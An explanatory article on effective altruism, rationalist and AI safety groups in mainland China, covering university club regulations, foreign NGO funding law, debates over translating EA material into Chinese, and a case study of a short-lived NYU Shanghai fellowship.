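# Effective altruism, rationalist and student AI safety groups in China

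## What these groups are and the conditions they work under

Since the late 2010s, a few small groups in mainland China have introduced students and young professionals to effective altruism, rationalist writing and AI safety through campus chapters, reading groups, Chinese-language courses and fellowships. The ideas and the ways of organising around them came mostly from Britain and the United States. This way of organising relies on universities, public names and donor money, all of which mainland rules restrict.

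### Three interests in one circle

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The name dates from 2011. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Our history*, its founders came up with the name while setting up an umbrella body for Giving What We Can (a community of donors) and 80,000 Hours (a careers organisation). EA is concerned with how people use their time as well as their money (see its introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*), which is why so much of its activity is career advice for students.

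The rationalist community is a group of readers and writers who study how to reason better. It centers on LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Many members were early to worry about advanced AI.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. Alignment is the part of this work that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. People disagree about how broad the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argues that it fits badly with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. The Chinese groups covered here belong to the narrower tradition that grew up around EA and LessWrong.

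Effective altruism, rationalism and AI safety often attracted the same small circle of people. Someone who asks where a year of work would do the most good will look for a very large problem that few people work on, and LessWrong writers had argued for years that advanced AI was such a problem. A student who accepted both arguments had a reason to go into AI safety, and could find the forums, reading lists and careers advice in the same few places. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a centre for the study of technology policy, describes how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse) and AI safety brought several communities together, partly through career advising and web forums. An insider's 2025 post on LessWrong, *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*,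 states more bluntly that AI safety "emerged from the rat/EA communities" ("rat" is short for rationalist). Numbers probably matter too, since a city with a dozen interested people will hardly sustain three separate clubs.

### From student club to career

In Britain and the United States, a newcomer typically joins a student club and takes its introductory fellowship, a free course of about eight weeks with set readings and weekly discussion. The student usually then goes to a conference to meet people already working on the problem, and after that takes a job or a research fellowship, which is a selective and usually paid placement under a mentor. The Centre for Effective Altruism has run its EA Global conferences since 2015. It reports that hundreds of students took part in the student-run courses it supported in 2020, and that 208 organisers took part in its eight-week training programme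 for university groups in 2022.

It is harder to establish how much the clubs matter. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began looking for founders for new clubs in 2026, cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks in which involvement in a university group was the most common career influence. The initiative has an interest in that finding, and the survey covered only people who ended up in the field, so it cannot show how many club members went elsewhere. Even in the United States, where the route into the field is easiest, the initiative counts AI safety clubs at only 37 of the top 100 universities.

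A club needs a room, a name it can put on a poster, and a founder willing to speak publicly and become known as the campus's AI safety person. The initiative lists that public role and the time involved as the two main burdens of founding a club. The sums of money are small. In *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, from July 2025, the American nonprofit Kairos offers AI safety clubs $500 to start with, then a budget for things like meals and room bookings, and regular calls with an experienced organiser. A club that isn't a legal entity spends the money through a card with a spending limit, provided by another nonprofit.

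A student group also needs an organiser who stays, or who hands over to a successor before graduating. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* sets a target of eight or more highly engaged members graduating each year from every pilot group by 2027, which assumes that each group survives several changes of leadership.

Later steps cost far more and involve going abroad. MATS, a research fellowship, offers its early 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend, computing worth $24,000, free housing and, for those who need it, the cost of a J-1, an American exchange visa. By its own count, 75 per cent of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Many of the jobs this route leads to are at donor-funded nonprofits, and mainland China has few comparable organisations.

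### What a university club must do to exist

A student society in mainland China may not hold any activity unless it has registered with its university. This rule comes from national measures issued in 2020, which are posted on China University of Petroleum's website as *高校学生社团建设管理方法* (2026). According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's rules for implementing them, *上海交通大学学生社团建设管理办法* (2020), the Communist Party group of the Ministry of Education and the central committee of the Communist Youth League issued the measures.

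To register, a student society needs twenty enrolled students as founders, none with a disciplinary record. It also needs a charter, at least one adviser from the university's staff and a department or research unit that agrees to supervise it. The university reviews every society each year and must refuse to renew one whose membership stays below twenty for long. Twenty members is a lot for a niche interest. EA Hong Kong, which mainland rules do not cover, drew between 8 and 20 people to its fortnightly socials in late 2023, even though it was eight years old and had two part-time organisers on grants.

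If a club counts as volunteering or public welfare, its adviser and main leaders must be Party members. Academic and technical societies are exempt from this rule, so a machine learning reading group probably faces fewer obstacles than a club that presents itself as charitable. The university's Youth League committee selects the leaders of every society, and they must rank in the top half of their class. Students may belong to at most two societies, which reduces the number of potential successors.

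Several grounds for refusal directly affect the chapter model. A university must turn down a society that students from different universities set up jointly, one that duplicates an existing society on the same campus, and one that is a member or branch of an outside organisation without the university's approval. Peking University's *北京大学学生社团管理办法* (2019), issued a year before the national measures, went further and barred its student societies from joining overseas organisations at all. A club with "effective altruism" in its name and a listing on the global movement's website is more exposed to these rules than a club with a blander name and no listing. Joint Chinese-foreign institutions must also use the national measures as their reference. One of these is NYU Shanghai, where an EA group failed to gain official approval, according to the group's founder.

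After registration, each activity still needs the consent of the adviser and the approval of the supervising unit. Under Tsinghua University's *共青团清华大学委员会学生课外活动申请与审批管理办法* (2020), the Youth League committee applies a stricter class of approval to events with more than 400 people, a foreign guest or overseas funding, and to lectures, forums and salons of any size on philosophy or social science. If ten students invited a visiting foreign philosopher to a salon on what people owe to strangers, both the topic and the guest would place the event in this class. The League's offices have three working days to reply or pass the application on, so delay may deter students less than having to describe the event to them.

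The national measures require universities to check regularly for unregistered societies and shut them down, but they don't specify how large a group of friends must be to count as a society. This leaves the status of small private gatherings unclear. Organisers who don't use posters, classrooms or the university's name are much harder to notice, but interested students also have a much harder time finding them.

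### Money and ties from outside the mainland

A registered society may not take outside money or sign an agreement with an outside body without approval, and it may not charge its members fees. Universities must set aside at least 20 yuan per student a year for societies. At a university of 20,000 students, that minimum comes to 400,000 yuan, which is shared among all the registered societies and is not available to unregistered groups.

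Foreign funding is also subject to the law on overseas NGOs, in force since January 2017. *中华人民共和国境外非政府组织境内活动管理法(英译文本)* (2018), from the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau, gives the 2016 version in English. NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*, last updated in August 2025, lists one later amendment, from November 2017. The law applies to nonprofits from anywhere outside the mainland, including Hong Kong. They must either register an office with the police or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, such as a public institution. Nonprofits that have done neither may not act on the mainland or finance anyone else to act for them there.

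Under Article 32, no person or organisation on the mainland may accept such a commission or such funding. Police can confiscate the money and warn those directly responsible, and in serious cases detain them for up to ten days. The same penalties apply to people on the mainland who knowingly cooperate. On a plain reading, the $500 grant and the capped card that make things easier for an American club would put a mainland student at legal risk unless the donor had first registered or filed.

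The law has gaps that matter to small groups. ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law* notes that the Ministry of Public Security had not formally defined a "temporary activity", and that it was unclear whether short meetings needed filing. Overseas NGOs working on the mainland may not recruit members there, but ASAE's *China's Overseas NGO Law*, written in 2017 for managers of professional associations, says that nothing in the law stops a Chinese citizen from joining a foreign NGO. A student who signs up alone for an online course is therefore in a different legal position from one who recruits classmates for a foreign charity. Exchanges between universities fall under separate state regulations, so academic collaboration is the more regular channel for foreign contact.

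### WeChat in place of a noticeboard

A group with no room and no public page relies on WeChat, the messaging and publishing app that most people in China use. Groups with nothing sensitive about them do so too. Zhao (2020), in *Beijing, China*, asked on an international chat site for users of Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, whether anyone else was in Beijing, and was offered a place in a WeChat group. A Shanghai writers' reading club has a page on Meetup, an events site, but its organiser says they rarely update it and announces the texts on WeChat.

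A registered student society has to file its social-media accounts with the university and get the adviser's agreement before it publicises an event. A private, invitation-only chat group doesn't have to do either, but it leaves almost no public record.

### Kinds of group

The movement's guide, *Types of groups*, distinguishes university, city and national groups. The national group is an umbrella organization that runs a website and coordinates translation. Mainland activity fits these categories poorly and is better divided into five kinds.

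Campus chapters recruit at one university and are directly subject to its club rules. City groups bring together professionals, expatriates and students from several universities. They don't answer to an adviser, but they also don't have a classroom to meet in. Online communities start with readers. On the Manifund fundraising page *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, the anonymous organisers of a mainland project describe publishing EA writing adapted for Chinese readers, then building in-person groups from the people it attracts. They say wealthy individuals in China provide most of their current funding.

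Courses and fellowships are another kind of group, because they can draw participants from many cities and end after some weeks without becoming a standing organisation. Other groups operate from outside the country, as circles of Chinese students abroad or as remote networks. *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* (Siddiqui, Lau, Obeyesekere and colleagues, 2023) lists one remote group, the China Global Priorities Group, which discusses China's role in global problems and looks for gaps in talent, but it does not give the members' locations.

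Hong Kong should be treated separately, because including its groups in a total for "China" would make the mainland look far more organised than anyone has shown it to be. EA Hong Kong began at the University of Hong Kong in 2015, registered as a company in July 2023 and had put 107 people through its introductory programme since 2020. Its social media is bilingual, and its organisers appear under their own names. A second group started at the university in June 2023. People do cross the border, though, and according to the Hong Kong entry, an influx of mainland students is expected as the city's universities admit more non-local applicants.

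### What the evidence consists of

The rules above exist as official texts, but the sources on the groups themselves are mostly English-language forum posts by organisers, expatriates and pseudonymous writers, along with a few funding pages. Siddiqui and colleagues list no group on the mainland, but they say they removed organisations, projects and contributors that preferred not to be public. There may have been no mainland groups to list, or those involved may have asked to be left out.

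Pseudonymous posts can also make claims broader than any one person could know to be true. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* dismisses foreign optimism about a Chinese AI guideline by saying that "No one in China is talking about it." Someone living in China can give a useful report of what friends and colleagues discuss, but can't know what everyone in the country is discussing.

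The available accounts are skewed. More are in English than in Chinese, because the forums are open to search engines and the WeChat groups are closed. More come from expatriates than from locals, because expatriates already write for those forums and usually risk less by doing so. People who have left can write freely about a group that failed, while those who stayed have reasons to keep quiet about one that still meets. As a result, the accounts probably make failure look more common than it was and overstate the role of foreigners. Funding pages are biased towards success. The anonymous organisers on Manifund claim "moderate success" while asking for $70,000, and have withheld the details that would let a reader check. A local organiser who got into serious trouble would have the strongest reason to publish nothing, so the worst outcomes may also be missing.

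## The decision to approach people one by one instead of publicly

Mainland rules make public organising difficult, and advice from within the movement also discouraged it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had helped to promote EA in Britain and the United States from its early days. In March 2018 he argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that most translation projects should wait, and that those into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest. For the time being, he wanted organisers to rely on person-to-person outreach, approaching a few selected people directly instead of publicising ideas widely.

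Todd said he had spent about a year researching EA and China, attended a retreat on the subject in Hong Kong, and overseen the funding and mentoring of one person who worked full-time on research and on advising Western organisations about China. He had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic conversational Chinese. This experience is a reasonable basis for an opinion, and his years of promoting EA in English are a stronger basis for his views on how first impressions last. His background is weaker evidence of how Chinese readers would react, and he described no trial of a Chinese text on actual readers.

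### Why a bad start would be hard to repair

Todd worried most about lock-in, the risk that a first translation or public impression becomes too fixed to correct. Websites and articles stay online for years, and people tend to keep the first account they hear. He cited the experience of his own organisation, 80,000 Hours. Many people still thought it was mainly about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), although its staff had said many times that this was not usually the best option.

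It was easy to make a bad first impression in Chinese. The early translation of "effective altruism" was 有效利他主义. According to Todd, its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the phrase sounded obviously foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not like. The last two characters, 主义, mean "-ism" and also end the Chinese words for socialism and Marxism.

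His other example is 生存危机 (literally "survival crisis"), a possible translation of "existential risk". It differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game series *Resident Evil*. A group that tells strangers it worries about 生存危机 could easily lose them before explaining anything. The example shows how a poor term can discredit an idea. But almost any Chinese student would catch the problem in a list of candidate terms, so the example supports asking native speakers early more than waiting for years. Todd offered no replacement for either term, and a reader soon asked in the comments whether there were any.

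Translators also had to adapt EA's examples and arguments for Chinese readers. English introductions to EA dwelt on giving to charities in Africa, but international giving is much rarer in China, and the government bars foreign nonprofits from raising money there. Chinese writers also rely more on historical analogies and old quotations, so Todd suggested quoting Mozi, who argued around 400 BC for concern towards all people, instead of the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer. A translator needs to write excellent Chinese and know EA in depth to make these choices well. Todd thought such people were scarce enough that it was better to wait for one.

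Censorship makes any mistake more damaging. Todd's post gives this point one sentence, but 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 career guide since updated, covers it at greater length. The guide describes a one-party system that is often wary of non-governmental groups seeking grassroots change, and it calls the blacklisting of an organisation a nearly irreversible setback. A muddled message that would take years to correct in Britain could end the project in China.

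He had two more reasons, neither specific to China. First, he thought the English materials were out of date. In his view, *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to EA, put too much weight on charity and global health, and translating it would spread a view of EA that the movement was trying to leave behind. Second, he thought mass outreach was a poor method anywhere. If a committed person puts in ten times the effort of a casual supporter, for example by donating 20 per cent of their income instead of 2, and directs it ten times as effectively, they have a hundred times the impact. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why he preferred reaching a handful of people to reaching a large audience.

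### A local movement written from scratch

Todd wanted people to build a local movement in China from scratch, inspired by EA but adapted to its setting. He framed the task by asking what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese.

Organisers would begin with friends, with members of the movement who spoke the language, and with the acquaintances of both. They would hold small events, and might then offer talks and discussion groups to a few especially promising audiences. Once there were around 100 people, they could start on written materials, which they would first test on people they already knew. They would release material to the public only after significant testing, beginning with books and podcasts and moving to short articles later.

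One objection is that people can't join a movement they have never heard of. Todd replied that in a recent survey of the movement, personal referral was the most common way people had joined, while media played a comparatively small part. But those respondents had joined a movement that already had books, websites and clubs in a language they understood. A friend's recommendation is more useful when the friend has something to send afterwards, and Todd conceded that existing media might have contributed to some of the referrals.

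The career guide belongs to the same effort, so it isn't independent support. Todd writes in it in the first person, and several passages match the post almost word for word. In the post, contact with a few people is the first stage of a Chinese movement, but in the guide 80,000 Hours wrote that it did not see a broad-based EA community in China as a key priority and thought efforts to build one were likely to be unhelpful. It wanted at least ten people in the existing movement to have studied or lived in China for three or more years, so that Western organisations would understand the country better. It also wanted a few strong connections with Chinese experts.

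A Chinese student who read both documents would have learned that the movement wanted to know China better but was in no hurry to have more Chinese members. The guide says it would be great to have more Chinese people involved, but advises that Chinese citizens who want to become China specialists should ideally already be significantly involved in the Western movement. This favours those who have studied or worked abroad.

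### What readers replied

The day after Todd's post appeared, David Moss pointed out in the comments that most of its arguments were about mass publicity, not translation. A group can, for example, translate three essays and show them to only twelve people. Todd admitted that he had conflated the two, but said that in practice people who translate material go on to share it widely. Moss knew several organisers of small groups who wanted texts in their own language to share privately. He doubted that a group could grow to 100 members without them.

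Moss also questioned treating lock-in as all-or-nothing. He argued that the next version of EA would need revising after a few years too, so the choice was whether to wait several years for a somewhat better message. He also thought that if fidelity to the ideas mattered so much, a translation might be safer than inviting people around the world to write their own versions.

A commenter from the Effective Altruism Foundation, which worked in Germany and Switzerland, strongly agreed with Todd. The commenter said the foundation's early mistakes had left a lasting impression that EA was only about donating, and that German newspapers kept bringing up Singer's views on infanticide. But the commenter also listed a lack of advanced material in German among the likely causes of these problems. Publishers had translated the two introductory books, while much of the more advanced material existed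 only in English, which suggests that translating too little was part of the problem.

An organiser of the Czech EA association thought any delay could be a mistake, because people able to build a group have other things to do and some will drift away if told to wait and make connections. He also feared that Todd's article would put off careful people, who were best placed to prevent a bad local version. But he agreed that China was extremely difficult and should not be treated as the typical case.

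Letian Wang, then living in the West, was the only commenter who wrote as a Chinese national. Wang broadly agreed with Todd, but wanted professional translators to produce a small core of texts, because ideas are hard to retain without something written, even among friends. Wang also gave the best argument against translation, which was that the first recruits would probably be students at elite universities and urban professionals who could already read English.

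Wang also argued that person-to-person outreach is not necessarily the discreet option in China because, to Wang's knowledge, the government closely monitors recruitment by foreign social movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had said that the police monitored their activities, kept them under 20 people and sometimes harassed them. Wang acknowledged that this was old, second-hand information and did not claim that the police would treat EA the same way. Still, the legal ban on recruitment by overseas NGOs supports the general worry, though giving a student a book may carry less risk than approaching one on a foreign charity's behalf.

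Another commenter suggested trying a more public approach in Taiwan first. That might have tested the vocabulary with little risk, but it could not have shown how mainland officials would respond.

### Did the advice delay Chinese work?

Five years later, someone asked on the same forum how to contact effective altruists in China. One reply in *question about contacting eas in china* (2023) recommended Todd, citing his basic Chinese and his year in the country, and added that because of his caution "most such efforts were delayed for many years". It ended by calling him the movement's most influential China expert, which reads as sarcasm. The commenter didn't name any delayed projects, so the claim needs checking against which projects did and didn't appear.

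The post fairly clearly had influence. A 2024 forum post about EA clubs for international high-school students in China links to it, and at least one anonymous mainland group cites its advice. Todd wrote in January 2022 that it had probably had some influence, since people still often asked him about it. He stood by the argument for China, but had become more favourable to expansion overall and wished he had stressed that reaching new languages was very important. He said his point had been to build a capable native-language team and then invest heavily in it, and he gave the Tianxia Fellowship, a programme in China, as a good example.

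By August 2022 Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had also called for bilingual people to help translate web content on AI safety, global catastrophic risks and EA, according to the EA Forum's *Translation* page. The call's title refers to "non-English languages" and doesn't mention Chinese specifically. It came more than four years after Todd's post, in which he had wanted organisers to hold back web content. If his advice delayed anything, it was most likely material such as introductory web pages, career guides and a public Chinese site. But nobody has published a list of shelved projects, and the shortage of translators Todd described would have slowed the work regardless of his advice.

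### The Chinese editions of *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*

Books, which are easier to date than websites, don't fit the complaint well. *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was published in English in 2019 and argues that AI systems should remain uncertain about what people want. On 9 October 2020, a reader on LessWrong asked whether there shouldn't be a Chinese translation. In the discussion, someone cited Todd's warnings as a reason for care. Then a person working on the translation at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reported that CITIC, a large Chinese publisher, had published one the month before. If that reply came promptly, the Chinese edition came out in autumn 2020, about a year after the original.

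Chinese readers had *Human Compatible* at least as early as readers of several languages that Todd was less strict about or didn't mention, and probably before Japanese readers. CHAI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) dates the Ukrainian edition to 2020 and the Japanese, Korean and Turkish editions to 2021. The Chinese and Japanese editions have the same title, *AI新生* (roughly "AI, new life"), which may be a coincidence.

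*The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about existential risk, so its translators could not avoid the term that had worried Todd. The Chinese title, *危崖*, means something like "perilous cliff" and does not use the term. Searches turned up no page that gives the Chinese edition's publisher or date, though a library catalogue presumably would.

The evidence linking both books to the movement is an undated forum post by gpcn, an account that writes about China-related work. gpcn wrote that the group of people pursuing careers on China and global priorities had grown since the 2018 guide, and that this had helped support both translations. gpcn didn't specify whether the help was money, checking drafts or introductions to publishers. Normally a local publisher decides that a foreign book will sell, buys the rights and hires a translator. CITIC might have published Russell's book without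 any help from the movement, and the movement could hardly have stopped it.

gpcn still advised against "broad-based, low-fidelity outreach" while announcing plans for more translations, and asked interested people to get in touch through a form. The distinction turns on how much of an idea survives the telling. A newspaper headline gives a new term a few words, whereas a book can spend a chapter on it and answer the reader's first objections. Books probably have other advantages that neither Todd nor gpcn mentioned. A mainland publisher deals with the state's requirements, the author's name is on the cover in place of a movement's, and a reader who buys a copy joins nothing.

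But a printed book is harder to correct than a web page, and Todd's example of a text that gave people a lasting wrong idea was a book, *Doing Good Better*. The German commenter also blamed two books. The Chinese editions' subject probably protected them more than their format did. Russell and Ord wrote about large risks, which the movement's leaders still regarded as urgent, and neither book was mainly about how to give to charity.

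Books of this sort also reach few people. In 2020 CITIC published *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in which 17 thinkers discuss AI in the light of Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism and Western philosophy. The book was a project of the Berggruen Institute, whose China centre had been bringing philosophers and AI scientists together since late 2017. According to the centre, it had sold over 6,300 copies by the end of the year, which is a tiny audience for a public campaign. The book came from outside the EA movement, but it was close to what Todd had asked for, which was writing on the subject that drew on Chinese traditions.

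Publishers did not wait for a settled vocabulary. Hunan Science & Technology Press published a Chinese edition of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which won a category for imported books at a Chinese award ceremony, as CHAI reported in *“The Alignment Problem” Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024). The 2023 complaint is therefore too broad, because long books about AI risk reached Chinese readers within a few years of the English originals. If Todd's caution held anything back, it was more likely the introductory material and visible groups that a curious reader might have looked for next.

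### Where caution defeats itself

Some invented numbers illustrate Moss's trade-off. Suppose a botched launch would set Chinese work back ten years, and waiting three years would cut the chance of botching it from 50 to 30 per cent. Waiting would then save two years on average but delay the work by three, so it wouldn't be worth it. If the setback were twenty years, waiting would save four and be worth it. Todd's argument is strongest on the length of the setback, because a blacklisted organisation may never get a second attempt and the damage could spread to other people whom officials connect with it, risks unlike any that a commenter in Prague or Berlin faced.

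The weakest assumption is the fall from 50 to 30 per cent, because time alone does not produce it. Organisers learn which words put readers off by testing them on readers. Todd's plan allows for this, but only after about 100 people have joined through conversation. By its own count, 80,000 Hours already knew of a WeChat group for Chinese speakers with around 100 members, as well as meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. Membership of a chat group does not show commitment, and many members may have lived outside the mainland, but the group was large enough to test a dozen translations of "existential risk" in an afternoon.

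Todd's other reasons would justify waiting indefinitely. English materials will always be a little out of date, and few people will ever both write superbly in Chinese and know EA thoroughly, especially if there is little in Chinese to attract them. Applied consistently, those reasons would have stopped MacAskill from publishing in English. Waiting also does not stop others from writing about the movement in Chinese under the name 有效利他主义, which was already in use when Todd objected to it.

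Moss and Wang both described versions of a middle course that was available from the start, which was to translate a few good texts, test them with small groups, and revise them where readers stumbled. This risks little lock-in, because a document that thirty people have seen can still be changed. It would also have reached people whom personal contact tends to miss. Outreach through friends and friends of friends finds people who already have a connection to the movement, and in China these were mostly people with good English and some experience abroad. A student without such friends had to come across EA alone, and in 2018 would have had to read about it mostly in English.

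## University and city effective altruism groups

The best-documented EA group on a mainland campus was a small one at NYU Shanghai, a joint university that New York University and East China Normal University founded in 2012. A student started the group in September 2022, ran an introductory fellowship for two consecutive semesters, failed to get the group registered and later moved to New York. The founder, who signs as Arghya and mentions the fellowship on a public forum profile, published a retrospective on the EA Forum in mid-2024, omitting other people's names for their privacy and security. Nearly everything known about the group comes from that post. The founder saw the fellowship and the negotiations firsthand but could only infer what the university's committee was thinking, and no account from the committee has turned up.

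### The Arete Fellowship at NYU Shanghai

The founder had been involved in EA for about a year and a half, and had taken an introductory fellowship and attended one EA Global conference. EA fellowships had already gone well at NYU's New York and Abu Dhabi campuses, which made the Shanghai campus seem an obvious place to run the next one.

Choosing people to run the group with was harder. In a comment that probably dates from this period, Arghya mentioned having applied to UGAP, the Centre for Effective Altruism's programme for new university groups, and said there was a long list of possible board members. Arghya worried about picking someone without meeting them in person, because some might only like the "hype" around EA, and a board member who soon dropped out could hurt the group's reputation. Someone Arghya consulted advised taking the risk.

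The fellowship shared its name, a Greek word for excellence or virtue, with one that Harvard's EA student group had developed and offered to other groups. Effective Altruism Duke's *Arete Fellowship Fall 2021* (2021), an invitation to students at Duke University, describes the programme as selective and available at dozens of universities. In Shanghai the name also had the advantage of not mentioning effective altruism. The advertising avoided EA terms too, although the fellowship's web address began with "ea".

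According to NYU Shanghai (2022), English is the language of instruction there, so the group could use the movement's texts in English and avoid the translation problem that had worried Todd. Each of the eight weeks had a topic, with a reading list, videos and discussion questions. The founder emphasized research and quantitative measures slightly more than the usual course does, believing that NYU students were more questioning and wanted the theory explained. Those who finished became "NYU Shanghai Arete Fellows" and received invitations to other EA projects and networks.

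Participants liked the weekly discussions most. One said that everyone in their group took an active part, which let them analyse the readings fully. Most complaints were about the readings. One participant wanted more variety and better control of their length, and another wanted more material on AI. A third asked for non-EA articles alongside the EA ones, because the jargon made it hard to tell what the writers meant, even for students taking a degree in English.

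The first semester also coincided with the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. On the forum, Arghya asked the movement's community health team to prepare strong answers for university organisers and others who would face difficult questions.

### The final semester's figures

The founder published results for the final semester only. Nine of 12 participants completed the course. Asked whether they would recommend it, 11 of 12 said "definitely" and the other said "maybe". Average satisfaction was 9.6 out of 10. About three participants later attended EA Global conferences, and about three decided to become vegetarian. About four took Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10 per cent of their income, or a trial version of it. One was strongly considering a career in AI safety.

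These numbers are less reliable than they look. The founder warned that few people answered the exit survey, because it went out after the school year had ended. That is hard to reconcile with the recommendation figure, which accounts for all 12 people. That question may have come from an earlier survey, or 12 may be the number who replied from a larger cohort. If only six people answered the question about pledges, four pledges would be two-thirds of respondents rather than a third. The counts probably also overlap, since a student keen enough to fly to a conference is also likely to sign a pledge.

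We also can't tell how much the course changed anyone, because students who sign up for eight weeks of reading about how to do good are likely to care about it already. Most of the written answers describe a change of outlook. One participant now wanted a career that was effective as well as lucrative, and another was thinking about donating to more charities. The most concrete answer came from someone who had begun evaluating popularity and bias in recommendation algorithms. That work addresses the harms of AI in a broad sense, but it isn't closely related to the concerns about loss of control that led the EA movement to AI safety.

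The founder found that eating out was difficult for the new vegetarians because few restaurants in Shanghai served purely vegetarian food, dishes sold as vegetarian often contained a little meat, and vegan restaurants cost much more than ordinary ones. This made it awkward for the group, which had no room of its own, to eat together.

### The attempt to register

According to the founder, NYU's New York campus has an open policy on clubs, but in Shanghai a Student Organizations Committee regulates them tightly. The founder said the committee's members were all Chinese nationals who had studied only at institutions in China, and that it often communicated with Chinese students in Chinese, which could make others feel excluded. A meeting with the committee's head was friendly, but concerns arose about foreign influence, especially because the proposed group had strong ties to the Centre for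 Effective Altruism in Oxford.

The founder suspected that the committee's lack of diverse viewpoints contributed to the difficulty. The national rules on branches of outside organisations are a simpler explanation, since even a committee with foreign members would have had to consider them. A group with 12 participants a semester would also have struggled to find the required 20 founders. The committee may well have been insular, but the founder's evidence about its motives is one friendly conversation and an outsider's impression of how it worked.

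The connection to Oxford is awkward for the whole chapter model, because the support that helps new organisers elsewhere became a reason to refuse the group in Shanghai.

The administration pressed the group to meet off campus or work with professors, and to merge with an existing club. The founder refused to merge with a club such as the philosophy or environmental club, because it would compromise EA's distinct mission. This objection has some merit, since EA asks people to compare causes before choosing one, and an environmental club has already chosen its cause. But a philosophy club could have discussed much of the reading list, and merging with one would have given the group an adviser and permission to meet.

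Working with professors might have been the better option. Students founded NYU Shanghai's Economics Society in April 2022, five months before the EA group began, as the economics department's official student organisation. It hosts outside speakers, so a student group could operate on that campus with a department's backing. At least some faculty have since taken an interest in AI ethics. In April, apparently of 2026, the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Culture held a panel on the document in which Anthropic, an American AI company, describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Two of the speakers were from philosophy, and NYU Shanghai described the event as the first in a series on AI and ethics. This doesn't show that a professor would have sponsored an EA group in 2022, and the founder doesn't report asking one.

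The group then went into what the founder called an indefinite pause. In the retrospective, the founder attributed the pause to both the restrictions and the loss of organisers, but added that they would have continued despite the problems if they had still been in Shanghai. If so, the lack of registration had made the group fragile, and it stopped because the founder left.

### The advice to participants not to continue

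Some participants wanted to keep organising, but the founder suggested that they reconsider. The founder was not fully confident that they could pass on EA's ideas without others misinterpreting them. In another country they could have learned as they went, but in China, the founder wrote, people had to look over their shoulders even in academic settings. The founder recommended that they build their knowledge and skills through other EA programmes.

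The risk to the students is a good reason for caution, because a student who expects to live and work in China has more to lose from running an unregistered society than someone about to move to New York. A founder who encouraged the students to continue and then left the country would have left them facing a risk the founder no longer shared.

The concern about misinterpretation is less convincing. It applies the lock-in argument from Todd's 2018 advice to a seminar of a dozen people, where mistakes can be corrected the following week. The founder had started with only 18 months' experience. Local students might also have had an easier time with the committee, since they could deal with it in Chinese, and they could have dropped the Oxford link that caused the objection.

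The group could have been handed over without another recruiting round, with three or four friends continuing to read together without a name, website or advertising. They may have done so. The founder doesn't mention it, but would have had good reason not to. On the available evidence, the advice seems right about running another advertised fellowship without approval, but too cautious about anything smaller. It also left new students with nobody on campus to ask.

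### What a group of this size could yield

If every cohort of 12 participants produced one serious candidate for AI safety, a group running two cohorts a year would produce two candidates a year. If a quarter of them (an invented figure) eventually worked in the field, a group that lasted only one year would add half a person to the field on average.

One cohort is too small to establish a general rate. Even if the 12 had been a random sample of students, one case in 12 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 0.2 to 38 per cent. With 24 participants a year, that range runs from one candidate every twenty years to nine a year. If the true rate were one in 12, about a third of cohorts of that size would contain no candidate, so an organiser who ran one fellowship and found nobody would have learned almost nothing about whether it worked.

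The group's lifespan matters more than its size. Suppose the group runs for one year, and at the end of each year has some fixed chance of finding a successor. At two candidates a year:

| Chance of a successful handover each year | Average life of the group | Candidates in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 2 years | 4 |
| 80 per cent | 5 years | 10 |

Doubling cohort size while the chance of handover stays at 50 per cent would give eight candidates. Raising the chance to 80 per cent instead would give ten, and would probably take less work, since it mainly means recruiting first- and second-year students and training one or two of them early.

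This is unusually hard at NYU Shanghai. The university says its students spend at least one semester at another NYU site. The founder wrote that they could spend two, and that the organisers were often among those away. A student who discovers EA in the first year and spends two of the remaining six semesters abroad has four left in Shanghai, which may not be consecutive. The founder also said that NYU's campuses had no unified EA community that could plan for departures and find replacements.

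A group can survive high turnover. *Running a project based intro fellowship* describes an Arete fellowship in a three-year-old group at Northeastern University's London campus, where about 1,250 of roughly 2,000 students at any time are first-years visiting from Boston. It reports that attendance fell and discussion was hesitant the previous year, but fewer participants dropped out after the organisers added a project and spent more time getting to know them. The London group survived with a population at least as transient as Shanghai's, so the lack of official approval in Shanghai seems more important than the founder's departure alone would suggest.

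Losing organisers can be enough to stop a group even where mainland club rules don't apply. Taiwan had an active community with regular reading groups in 2017, but meetings stopped as leaders and other organisers went abroad to study or work, according to *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*. In 2023 Indonesia's group of about 40 people depended on one overstretched expatriate who was likely to leave within a year. Someone had tried and failed to start a group there two or three years earlier. Mainland campus groups also lose organisers, and club rules make replacements harder to recruit.

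### Shanghai's city group and the student who found none

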